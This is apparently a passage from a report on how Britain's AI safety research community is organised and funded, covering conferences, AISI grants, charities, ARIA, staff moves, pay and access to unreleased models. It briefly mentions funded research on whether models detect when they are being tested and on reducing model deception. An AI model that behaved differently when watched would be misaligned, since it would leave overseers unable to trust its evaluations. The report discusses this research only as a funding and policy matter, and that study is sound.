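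This is weak evidence against university ties. The San Diego summary describes a review of 445 benchmarks as a collaboration but doesn't name the collaborators, who could easily include academics. The partners AISI chooses to present in the summaries are mostly companies and other parts of government.

Counting ties from the papers themselves would also have problems. MATS's *Xander Davies* describes a man who leads AISI's red-teaming group, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, and is also a doctoral student at Oxford. If he writes with an AISI colleague, the tie could count as internal to AISI or as a link with Oxford. Gyevnár's affiliation changed from Edinburgh to Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh between his two papers with Kasirzadeh, so the first paper links Britain and America while the second links two people at the same American university, although Kasirzadeh by then also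 had a post at Google DeepMind in London. The British groups are so small that a few cases like these could change the result.

### Conferences and workshops

Conference programmes show some of the opportunities researchers had for conversations that joint papers don't record. Four meetings held in Britain between November 2025 and November 2026 published speaker lists.

| Meeting | Organisers | Speakers or talks listed | From UK universities outside Oxford and Cambridge |
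|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK All-Hands, Manchester, November 2025 | Responsible AI UK | 9 speakers | Affiliations not given |
| London Alignment Workshop, March 2026 | FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit | 6 speakers | 0 |
| Technical AI Safety Conference, Oxford, May 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the company Noeon Research | 8 speakers | 1 |
| UK AI Research Symposium, Edinburgh, November 2026 | Two Edinburgh-based AI centres, with UKRI, Responsible AI UK, the AI hubs and doctoral centres | 57 contributed talks | 54 |

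The Edinburgh meeting, known as UKAIRS, is the best evidence that academics outside Oxford and Cambridge meet as a national group. The 54 talks came from 21 universities, as far apart as Stirling and Exeter. One speaker was from Oxford and none was from Cambridge. Eighteen of the talks came from Edinburgh, the host. This was the symposium's second meeting, after one at Northumbria University in 2025.

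But UKAIRS covers British AI research as a whole. Its talks included ones on ketamine treatment, fragments of computer hardware design and the copyright of museum collections. Only one, by Joshua Krook of Southampton, had existential risk in its title. A few others count as safety in a broad sense, such as Des Higham's talk on attacks that fool text-recognition software, and UKAIRS's *Poster Sessions* includes a poster from King's on safety in systems made of several AI agents. The programme lists no speaker from AISI.

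Funding partly determines who attends. The UKAIRS organisers accepted contributions to the first symposium only from people with recent UKRI funding, so an academic whose only grant came from an American charity could not have presented. The 2026 call also included researchers eligible for such funding. A shortage of frontier safety talks may therefore reflect who receives public grants as well as what British academics study.

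Frontier safety has its own meetings, and few British academics from outside Oxford and Cambridge appear on the programmes. The *London Alignment Workshop* featured two speakers from Google DeepMind and one each from Oxford, Johns Hopkins, Apollo Research and Truthful AI. None of the four members of its programme committee was from a British university. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 200 people came, so British academics may well have been in the audience. The event was off the record by default, so it provides little evidence of who talked to whom.

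Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial was the exception at Oxford, where he spoke on proving that machine learning systems are robust. The *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* was free, had room for 300 people and invited back those who had come in 2024 and 2025. Any British researcher can join this recurring meeting, but its academic organiser is an Oxford institute.

AISI held its own invitation-only conference in London in October 2025. Irving (2025), AISI's chief scientist, advertised it in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post on a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He wanted experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety. This could eventually produce new safety specialists at British universities, though their first tie to the field would be to AISI.

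Responsible AI research is better organised nationally. Responsible AI UK holds an annual, invitation-only *RAi All-Hands Meeting* for the consortium's leaders, early-career researchers and funded projects. Speakers in 2025 included Marion Oswald, who leads a project on AI in law enforcement, and Maria Liakata, whose project is on the limits of language models in medicine. The next meeting is due in January 2027. No university outside Oxford and Cambridge appears to run an equivalent meeting for frontier safety.

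None of the nine speakers in Manchester was on the speaker list in London or Oxford. That fits the divide Roytburg and Miller found, but the lists are too short to prove much. The London and Oxford safety meetings had no speakers in common either, although they took place ten weeks apart and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind sat on the committee of one and spoke at the other. Responsible AI UK helped to organise the Edinburgh symposium, but none of its nine Manchester speakers is on that programme. Organisers like to vary their speakers, so lists of participants would be a much better test.

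British researchers also meet abroad. AIGI, the Oxford institute behind the May conference, ran a workshop on technical AI governance in Vancouver in 2025. The workshop received 80 submissions, and its four invited speakers included an AISI researcher. An academic in Bristol or Edinburgh may find an international conference as natural a place to meet AISI's staff as London.

The two sides in Britain have at least one indirect link, through two London organisations that are not universities. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, spoke at the London Alignment Workshop in March. In June, he appeared on stage at London Tech Week's *Securing the Future of AI* with Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body concerned with the social effects of AI. Her colleague Octavia Field Reid then joined the community panel at the Edinburgh symposium, the national academic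 meeting.

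## Who funds the research

Because researchers can share a funder for years without meeting, a shared funder is evidence of a community only if its grants bring the recipients together or give them enough security to specialise. AISI's grants are the best place in Britain to look for either effect, because AISI picks the recipients for their work on AI safety.

### AISI's first grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s first grant programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, paid up to £200,000 per project for research on keeping society and its infrastructure safe as AI spreads into them. According to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 300 applications came in from Britain and abroad. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20. Fewer than 7% of applications succeeded, and the grants totalled at most £4 million.

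Eleven universities outside Oxford and Cambridge, including Ulster, Coventry and East Anglia, led 13 of the 20 projects. Oxford led three, Cambridge one, and other bodies, such as the Alan Turing Institute, the remaining three. By contrast, most of the British academics on the Future of Life Institute's membership list are at Oxford or Cambridge.

The grants did much less to connect these universities. Fourteen universities outside Oxford and Cambridge took part as leaders or partners, and the grants joined three of the 91 possible pairs: East Anglia with Sussex, Glasgow with Edinburgh, and Southampton with UCL. No university was in more than one of these pairs. A fourth project joined Cambridge with Anglia Ruskin. Thirteen of the 20 projects involved only one organisation.

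The size of the grants may explain some of this. A £200,000 grant pays for little more than one researcher and some of a professor's time, and splitting it between two universities requires two sets of contracts. Other British seed grants may be shared between universities just as rarely. The recipients may also have met at AISI's events, which wouldn't appear in a list of awards. But if AISI is what connects them, the network fails the stricter test of holding together without AISI.

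The projects also differ in how closely they relate to frontier AI. The table sorts them by their titles and AISI's brief descriptions of the portfolio, so one or two could belong in a neighbouring row.

| Subject | Led by universities outside Oxford and Cambridge | Led by Oxford or Cambridge | Led by other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI agents behave or make choices in general | 2 | 2 | 0 |
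| One use, misuse or technical setting of general-purpose AI | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Other effects of AI on work, services and safety | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The top row includes Edinburgh's project on agents in games and Yali Du's project at King's, which evaluates whether systems of generative agents cooperate. It also includes two Oxford projects, one on the safety of agents that operate a computer and the other on how an AI system should handle hard choices.

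The middle row includes projects such as the one at Southampton and UCL on models that can work out where a photograph was taken. This work could count as frontier safety because a stalker could misuse such a model, but its subject is privacy. In the bottom row, Carl Macrae at Nottingham is working out how to investigate and learn from AI incidents, and researchers at Coventry are studying the risks of developing self-driving vehicles with synthetic data.

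Even on a generous count that combines the top two rows, fewer than half of the 13 projects concern general-purpose AI. None of the three pairs of universities is in the top row. The ties these grants created outside Oxford and Cambridge mostly concern AI safety in the broad sense.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's second large scheme, the Alignment Project, focuses on frontier safety. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and later grew to £27 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 of them. The average is about £450,000 per project, more than twice the largest systemic grant.

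Much of the money for the Alignment Project comes from outside the AI Security Institute. The coalition behind the project includes Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, UKRI and several AI companies, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invited researchers at non-profits and companies to apply, as well as those at universities.

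At least two of the Alignment Project's 60 projects are very probably at UK universities outside Oxford and Cambridge. In February 2026, LSE's *Research Officer in Economic Theory and AI Alignment* advertised a post on an AISI-funded alignment project led by Matthew Levy of LSE and Balazs Szentes of the University of Hong Kong. The same month, King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* advertised a post with Carmine Ventre on a project that AISI had selected and EPSRC was funding. Neither advert mentions the Alignment Project, but the subject, timing and funders all match. The full list of awardees would show the true share of projects outside Oxford and Cambridge.

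Both projects use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. The standard example is a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 gains nothing by bidding less, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. AI developers would like similar rules for agents whose goals they can't inspect, so that an agent does best by behaving honestly.

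Levy and Szentes are studying settings where AI systems deal with each other and with people. Ventre's project starts from a weakness in the usual theory, which assumes that participants reason perfectly. AI agents don't, so a rule meant to make honesty the best strategy might fail because an agent miscalculates. To model this, King's College London plans to use ideas from behavioural economics, which studies how people depart from perfect reasoning.

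LSE and King's are a few minutes' walk apart, and their two projects are closely related. But LSE's co-leader is in Hong Kong, and Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead another Alignment Project award on mechanism design. AISI may have helped to start a small international community on this subject that includes LSE and King's.

The other visible awards follow the same pattern. AISI chose three projects to illustrate the portfolio's range, and none has a British leader. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reported two more projects at Stanford, bringing its total to at least three. One of these two, by Benjamin Van Roy, aims to develop a general mathematical model of how training could produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk.

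Three researchers in Tübingen won a two-year grant from the British government to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. The ELLIS Institute (2026) said the grant would pay for five people to work on this full-time. Paoletti's team at King's, the largest of the three clear frontier groups outside Oxford and Cambridge, has four people.

Some money stays in the country that supplies it. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that Canada's safety programme was funding its two researchers' projects under the scheme. Ventre's EPSRC funding looks like a British version of this arrangement. Even so, the British government is supporting alignment research wherever it finds good proposals. This is sensible if the aim is to solve alignment quickly, but it does little to build a community at British universities.

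### How long the money lasts

In February 2026 the government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had stated on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expected to run further academic grant programmes, but no direct replacement appears to have opened by early December.

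AISI's third scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 for research on subjects including cyberattacks, misuse and safeguards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund was worth £5 million. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, open to academics and non-profits in any eligible country. If every winner received the maximum, there would be 25. AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners, so outsiders cannot count how many are at British universities.

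The posts are short, and three of the frontier safety jobs that these universities advertised in early 2026 end within about four months of each other. Paoletti's charity-funded post at King's ends in October 2027. LSE had funding for its researcher until the end of December 2027, and King's had funding for Ventre's researcher until the end of February 2028. LSE and King's say they may extend the two AISI-backed posts, subject to funding.

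Short contracts are normal for postdocs in every science, but in older fields the next grant often comes from a standing programme. An alignment researcher at LSE in late 2027 will depend on charity funding unless AISI has opened a new funding scheme.

### Charities and ARIA

Until the UK's Alignment Project, charities were the main source of grants for technical alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest charity in the field, funded about $12 million of alignment and oversight projects worldwide in 2024. Open Philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet. By that estimate, the Alignment Project's initial £15 million (around $20 million) was more than the charity spent on such work that year.

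The best-documented charitable grant to a university outside Oxford and Cambridge is Paoletti and Simeone's £300,000 at King's College London. Although the grant is small, it has involved people at three such universities. King's first advert for a researcher on the project listed Mehran Hosseini of Manchester as a team member, and by March 2026 King's listed Simeone under Northeastern University London (King's College London, 2026). This is better evidence of a frontier tie between British universities than anything in the systemic grants. However, Simeone was a professor at King's when he won the money, so his part of the tie came from changing jobs.

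Charities and AISI increasingly support the same work. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges grants from AISI's Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Schmidt Sciences, an American charity, pays into the Alignment Project directly and has described it as a source of grants for academic researchers. British academics may therefore have fewer places to apply than the number of funders suggests.

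Some support comes as computing time, which makes Bristol more important than its small frontier group would suggest. The university hosts Isambard-AI, one of Britain's most powerful supercomputers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) credits AISI with providing access to the machine and thanks Bristol's staff for fixing problems. The work came from Geodesic Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving supports through an organisation in Cambridge. The researchers presented it at LISA in London and at the Constellation Institute.

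The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund ambitious research with a high chance of failure, belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition and runs its own safety programme. It launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a planned £59 million, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. The programme aims to have an AI system supply a mathematical proof that its plan stays within stated safety limits, and a simpler program check the proof before anyone acts on the plan. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could rely on the checker without trusting the AI.

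The hard part is describing the world in mathematics accurately enough for a proof to be useful. A proof that a power grid will stay stable is worthless if the model of the grid leaves out a faulty transformer. This work attracts logicians and programming-language specialists, who may have no interest in language models and no contact with the people who study them. ARIA could therefore strengthen a separate British speciality without bringing it closer to the groups at King's or Bristol.

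### General money for AI

These sums are small compared with Britain's overall spending on AI research. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030. Total funding for the Alignment Project, including foreign and private contributions, is less than 2% of that. UKRI's priorities include explainable AI and systems that keep a person involved in decisions, both of which can count as safety research in the broad sense. They also include AI agents and sustainable computing, where the money could go towards making systems more capable or cheaper.

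Little of the funding is meant for frontier safety, as the largest recent awards show. In June 2026 UKRI announced up to £60 million for two national AI laboratories, after first planning one laboratory with £40 million. Each was to get about £8 million at the start, and the rest would depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. UCL leads one laboratory, SOFAIR, in partnership with Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh.

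David Barber, who already runs the UCL hub on generative models, leads the SOFAIR laboratory. According to the University of Edinburgh, he wants new kinds of open-source model that make fewer basic mistakes and reduce Britain's dependence on a handful of suppliers. Fewer mistakes would make AI safer in the broad sense, but the stated aims do not include preventing misuse or loss of control. Openness can make misuse harder to prevent, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to drop its safeguards. The laboratory will create ties between UCL and Edinburgh, but Oxford and Cambridge will be part of the same network.

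The laboratories could still produce safety researchers indirectly. DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* describes £2 million set aside at each for at least ten doctoral students. Some of them may choose to work on how the new models fail, though the terms don't require it.

The Turing AI Fellowships are even less related to AI safety. In November 2026 UKRI gave 20 fellows more than £39 million. That is nearly £2 million each, over six times Paoletti's grant. Seventeen of the fellows are experts in other disciplines who will use AI in their own research. Thiago Sogo Bezerra at King's will use it to measure neutrinos, which could help with monitoring nuclear reactors, and Neil Cummins at LSE will use it to read more than a million handwritten wills.

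Jocelyn Monroe's project at Oxford is closer to AI safety. She plans to use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events. That could help safety engineers, since the failures they fear most are also rare, but it is primarily a physics project. The other three fellowships aim to attract AI researchers to Britain. Even if all three went to safety researchers, they would be a small part of the scheme.

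A reliable figure for the safety share of UKRI's AI spending would require reading and classifying the grants one by one, because keywords such as "robust" also match grants that aren't about safety. The same problem applies to spending by Responsible AI UK and the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research. The frontier share looks close to zero, at least for the laboratories and fellowships.

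### The October 2026 Budget

The government's newest funding includes an extra £120 million for AISI itself. This is part of a package that HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) to spread the benefits of AI, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the total at more than £700 million, so AISI's share is at most about a sixth. Hürriyet Daily News also reported £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

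The government does not appear to have said how much of AISI's increase will go on grants. The three grant schemes total at most £36 million, a tenth of the £360 million in government backing that The New York Times reported in May. A rough guess is that grants will also get a tenth of the new money, or £12 million. Universities outside Oxford and Cambridge would get about £8 million of that if they won the same share as they did of the systemic grants.

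That guess is probably too high. Companies, charities and other governments supplied part of the £36 million, and a worldwide scheme like the Alignment Project would leave British universities with a smaller share. AISI also has strong reasons to spend the increase on its own staff and computers, to keep up with models that improve every few months. But it could equally spend far more on grants than before. A standing programme of even £2 million a year would do more for an academic career than another single large round.

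### Whether AISI should fund research at all

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it must avoid overstretching them. They would rather see it support British testing firms and lead research in a few neglected areas, including verification and how to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. They suggest that AISI work on these with ARIA, which already exists to fund research.

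The concern about staff time is reasonable because AISI is unusually hands-on with its grants. Each applicant shortlisted for the Alignment Project was to spend four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor. If sponsors spent half a day a week on each of the 101 proposals, this stage alone would take about 200 working days, or most of a year for one person. AISI also promises successful applicants expert support throughout their projects, which takes time from people who could be testing models.

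The AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its grants as a way to do more research than its staff could alone. Its job advert for the alignment team said that it combines in-house research with work it commissions and steers through the Alignment Project, so that it can work at scale. When OpenAI joined the scheme, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research there, said that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams needed to test different assumptions. OpenAI has an interest in being seen to support outside research, but her argument also applies to AISI, because hiring more staff would not correct a mistaken assumption that they all shared.

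The more AISI steers the research it funds, the less independent that research is. AISI chooses the projects, helps write the proposals, supplies mentors and pays recipients after they meet each milestone. This probably makes the research more useful to AISI, and it gives newcomers such as economists a quick way into the subject. It also ties recipients more closely to AISI than to each other, and gives academics a reason to adopt AISI's view of which problems matter.

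Cavanaugh and Camilleri's objection applies more strongly to AISI running the grants than to AISI having a say in who gets them. A research council has the staff to handle applications and contracts, while AISI knows which questions about frontier models are still open. They have already divided the work this way. EPSRC and Innovate UK, another part of UKRI, managed the assessment of the systemic grants, and EPSRC funds Ventre's project at King's with AISI's approval.

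## Staff moves between universities, the AI Security Institute and London labs

Academics who receive AISI grants stay in their university posts, but those who take jobs at AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind usually leave. These moves could strengthen ties between British universities, because people who change employers keep many of their old contacts. The moves could also empty frontier safety groups that have only a handful of members. The outcome depends on whether researchers leave for good, go for a fixed period, hold two posts at once or come back.

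### Four kinds of move

When a researcher leaves a university permanently for AISI or a company, the move supports the idea of a London cluster that universities supply with researchers. The researcher may still co-author papers with former colleagues but no longer supervises students at the university. If the researcher later moves to California, the departure is better evidence of an international community.

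In a secondment, the university lends a member of staff and keeps their job open. Secondments would support a national academic community if people from several universities worked at AISI together and stayed in touch after they returned to their universities. Their ties to each other would then remain in the network even if AISI were removed from it.

A joint appointment splits a researcher's time between a university and another employer, so the university takes part in the London cluster as well as supplying it with staff. These appointments are easiest for academics who work near the other employer's office, which favours UCL, Imperial and King's over Edinburgh or Newcastle.

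The best sign that universities can sustain a community of their own is that staff return to them from the AI Security Institute or London labs, because they bring back experience and can teach it. Someone who returns to a different university from the one they left also links the two universities.

If Britain has several separate AI safety communities, their members should leave for different kinds of employers. For example, York's safety engineers might go to carmakers and hospitals, while people who study language models might go to AISI.

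Staff moves can create ties between universities while also taking researchers away from them. In an invented example, ten academics from ten universities spend two years at AISI, and four then return. Those four could create up to six ties between universities, one for each pair, which is twice as many as AISI's systemic grants created. But the universities have lost 20 person-years of work, and six of the academics have left for good.

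### A sample of careers

The three below, all from UCL, are examples of people who have held a post or trained as researchers at UCL, Imperial, King's or Edinburgh and have also worked at AISI or a company that builds frontier models. They were found in a non-exhaustive search of public biographies and news reports, as of early December 2026, and many more people would qualify.

| Person | Link to UCL | Other employers | Kind of move |
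|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Souly | Trained in the DARK lab | AISI, where she tests frontier models | Departure |
| Tim Rocktäschel | Doctorate, later professor and head of the DARK lab | Oxford, Meta AI and Google DeepMind | Return, with a joint appointment |
| David Silver | Professor | Google DeepMind, then his own company, Ineffable Intelligence | Joint appointment |

Souly made the only one-way move. Rocktäschel's move counts as a return because he earned his doctorate at UCL and later came back, although he has also worked for Google DeepMind while at UCL. Nobody in the sample was on secondment.

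Three people are far too few for meaningful percentages, and choosing them by where they ended up makes movement look more common than it is. A proper test would start with everyone who finished a relevant doctorate at, say, King's in 2021 and find where each now works. Three departures would matter much more in a class of ten than in a class of 300. News reports don't cover people who stay where they are, and people who leave research often stop updating their web pages.

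Most AISI researchers have no public biography on its site, so the absence of Imperial, King's and Edinburgh from the published ones means little. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and probably employs graduates of all three universities.

The sample also leaves out moves between universities, such as Joar Skalse's from Oxford to King's and Osvaldo Simeone's from King's to Northeastern University London, which may do more to connect the universities. Some of these moves are abroad, such as Balint Gyevnár's from Edinburgh to Carnegie Mellon.

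### Professors with a second employer

Silver held a joint appointment at UCL and DeepMind, and kept his UCL professorship after leaving the company. He was one of DeepMind's first employees and helped to create AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. After a sabbatical, he left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

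That is good for UCL, but it adds little to AI safety there, because Silver's research is about making AI more powerful. He wants to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, which would learn from its own experience instead of from human writing. A safety researcher might want to study such a system closely, because a model that discovers its own strategies could be harder to understand, but Kahn mentions no safety work at the company.

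Rocktäschel's case is more encouraging, because Souly trained in his UCL lab and then moved to AISI. A professor with a company post can show students which problems matter at the frontier and introduce them to people working on those problems. But someone who spends four days a week at a company cannot supervise as many students as a full-time professor, and may be unable to discuss the most interesting part of the company work with them.

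More companies are now competing for such people. Fortune (2026) described Ineffable as one of the "neolabs", frontier AI companies launched in the past two years, many of them by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Academics who turned down the older companies may now get offers from new ones started by former colleagues.

### Oxford's route into AISI

Oxford is the only university the AI Security Institute (AISI) names when describing where its senior technical staff came from. In June 2026, AISI listed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as its research director. AISI says Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, previously held that post. Xander Davies, who helps lead AISI's work on breaking models' safeguards, is also a doctoral student at Oxford.

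AISI therefore has both senior and junior people from Oxford, at least one of whom is affiliated with both institutions. A research director from Oxford knows which Oxford students are good and which professors to call about a new problem. UCL has also trained AISI researchers, including Souly, but AISI does not link any of its listed leaders to UCL, Imperial, King's or Edinburgh.

AISI's early research partnerships had a similar slant. Its *Academic Engagement* page, which dates from when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, invited academics to join projects without changing jobs. The projects usually lasted four to six months, and AISI offered some of the academics money or computing time. This would be an excellent way to link universities without taking their staff, but the three example partners were at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford.

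Universities outside Oxford and Cambridge did much better in AISI's systemic grants than in its partnerships. People from outside AISI helped to assess the grant applications, while a partnership can begin with a phone call to somebody the staff already know. The difference is what one would expect if personal contacts explained it, but three examples can't establish that they do.

### Where people go after AISI

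Most of the people known to have left AISI in 2026 did not go to universities. If its staff regularly returned to universities, AISI would be training academics as well as hiring them.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, left to found Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment theory and on automating alignment research. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team co-founded it, and more of the team were due to follow. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London, and aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, more than four times the total budget of the Alignment Project, which Irving's team ran.

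Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the end of September for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stays on as vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on AISI's strategy, as its chief executive.

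None of these five people is known to have gone to a British university. The move to Berkeley and the fellowship at Stanford suggest that working at AISI is part of an international career. An academic who leaves Edinburgh for AISI may go on to leave the UK.

Organisations announce senior appointments but rarely junior ones. If a junior AISI researcher took a lectureship at Leeds, the only trace might be a new line on a staff page. The departures do show that AISI's leaders, who have the most valuable contacts, have not been moving to universities outside Oxford and Cambridge.

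### Pay

British universities typically pay a postdoc between £40,000 and £55,000. The AI Security Institute's lowest technical grade starts at £65,000 and its highest pays £145,000, according to its *Misuse Red Team* advert of September 2026. A postdoc who moved would gain at least £10,000 a year, and an experienced one could gain far more.

AISI adds a large technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top grade, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Pension contributions, which are 28.97% of the salary alone, add about £21,600. To match this, a university would have to pay one researcher far more than colleagues of the same rank, and would usually need a grant to cover it.

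AISI offered £105,000 to £135,000 for posts at its fifth and sixth levels in both 2024 and 2026. Inflation has reduced the value of that pay, while companies have been raising their offers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting first-rate technical people to government despite paying less than private firms.

AISI's pay gap with companies is much wider than its gap with universities. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". In October 2026 Anthropic was offering £145,000 for a personal assistant in London (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic offers £145k for London personal assistant amid AI agent boom*), the same as the most AISI pays a researcher below its senior leaders.

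Charities can also pay more than universities. Resolution says that its pay is well above what academics and non-profit staff normally earn, although it will not match the shares that frontier companies give employees. Pay can't be the only reason people move, since anyone who cared only about money would not choose AISI, but it does explain why a researcher with a mortgage and a two-year contract might leave a university, whatever they thought of AISI's mission.

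### Computing power and unreleased models

Many experiments on frontier safety need large amounts of computing power. If a researcher finds that a training method reduces deception in a small model, testing whether the effect holds in bigger ones means repeating the training several times at each size. At a university, the researcher may have to apply for time on a shared machine, wait for a decision and stop when the allocation runs out.

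AISI has an advantage in attracting staff because it gets priority on the government's AI computing programme, which is worth more than £1.5 billion. The programme includes Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol's supercomputer, so a Bristol academic may have a stronger claim to time on it after leaving to join AISI. AISI has also arranged time on the machine for people outside the institute, so academics don't always have to move to use it.

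Access to unreleased models is harder to share. Academics can usually send questions to a model once a company launches it, but they can't normally test it before launch, while there is still time to fix it. AISI often can. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, which university groups had no access to test.

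Early access to models also affects publication. If an academic spends six months studying a model that the company then replaces, reviewers may question whether the results still matter. AISI staff can begin months earlier and can sometimes influence the model.

It is less clear how much AISI staff learn about how companies build their models. AISI says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both could be true if companies describe their general methods but withhold the details, in which case a researcher who wanted those details would have to join a company.

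### Speed of hiring

A university usually needs a grant before it can create a research post. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025, and LSE and King's did not advertise jobs on their AISI-funded projects until February 2026. A candidate who was free in September would have needed another income for at least five months.

AISI has its own budget of £66 million a year and can recruit when a team needs someone. Candidates for the red-team post faced up to six hiring stages, including a research interview, a technical assessment and a meeting with senior leaders, followed by security checks. But AISI can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, which removes one obstacle for the many foreign researchers at British universities.

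However, AISI had no technical vacancies on its careers page in November 2026. It described its technical team as 100 people in an August 2025 job advert, and as "over 100" more than a year later. These round numbers could hide some growth, but they suggest that AISI's recent hiring has mostly replaced people who left. Some of the £120 million in the October Budget could fund additional posts.

The companies are expanding faster. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking record amounts of office space in the city and that local start-ups were under pressure. Office space is an imperfect guide to research jobs because sales staff and personal assistants use it too. But if start-ups, which can offer shares and set their own salaries, struggle to compete for staff, university departments will find it even harder.

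### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's early access to models depends on the goodwill of companies and, as became clear in autumn 2026, on the American government. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that autumn without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had never done this before.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies had always given AISI access voluntarily.

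The White House dropped the request the following month. The Telegraph first reported the decision on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributed the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a delay of 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. The delay was longer for Mythos 5.1, with at least 32 days between its release and the news that Anthropic was free to share it.

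Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can no longer be sure of getting access to new models. Losing access for a few weeks would not change many careers, but losing it for a year would remove one of AISI's main attractions. Researchers who had left universities for early access would then have a strong reason to move again, probably to a company.

Universities would gain little from AISI's loss, because they depend on the same companies and have less influence with them. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting that Stan cites, the American government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a restriction would affect British academics as much as government officials.

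### Contacts gained and supervisors lost

People who move can spread methods that are hard to learn from papers. A researcher who has spent two years breaking models' safeguards knows which attacks to try first and which results are probably mistakes. AISI pays for conferences and outside collaborations and lets many staff publish, so those who join from a university can keep working with that university. Other countries' institutes and independent testing organisations already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. A student who learned Inspect at UCL could start work at AISI with less training, and someone returning to UCL from AISI could teach it.

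This benefit is limited because AISI keeps much of its research private, so a former employee can't teach all of it to students. Universities also don't need staff moves to get AISI's Inspect software, because any of them can download it.

The opposing argument is that the community has few people to lose. The three clear frontier groups outside Oxford and Cambridge have about nine identifiable members between them. If AISI had to replace a tenth of its technical staff each year, it would need about ten recruits, more than all three groups have. Most of those recruits would come from elsewhere, but two departures from the same small team could end it.

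Losing a supervisor does more damage than losing a postdoc. A professor who takes on one doctoral student a year will have trained ten researchers after a decade, and some of them will have students of their own. When the professor leaves, current students need a new supervisor, who may know little about the subject, and the university may hire a specialist in something else. Crane found that a few productive scientists hold a research network together, and the problem is worse because AISI and the companies most want to hire these same people.

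Resolution's founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. The founders accept that a shortage of experienced researchers is holding the field back and that they may worsen it by recruiting the same people as everyone else. They do not plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and they have asked for ideas on how the field could create something like postdoc positions for such researchers. Every employer benefits when somebody else trains new researchers, so each has an incentive to leave training to universities while hiring away the people who do it.

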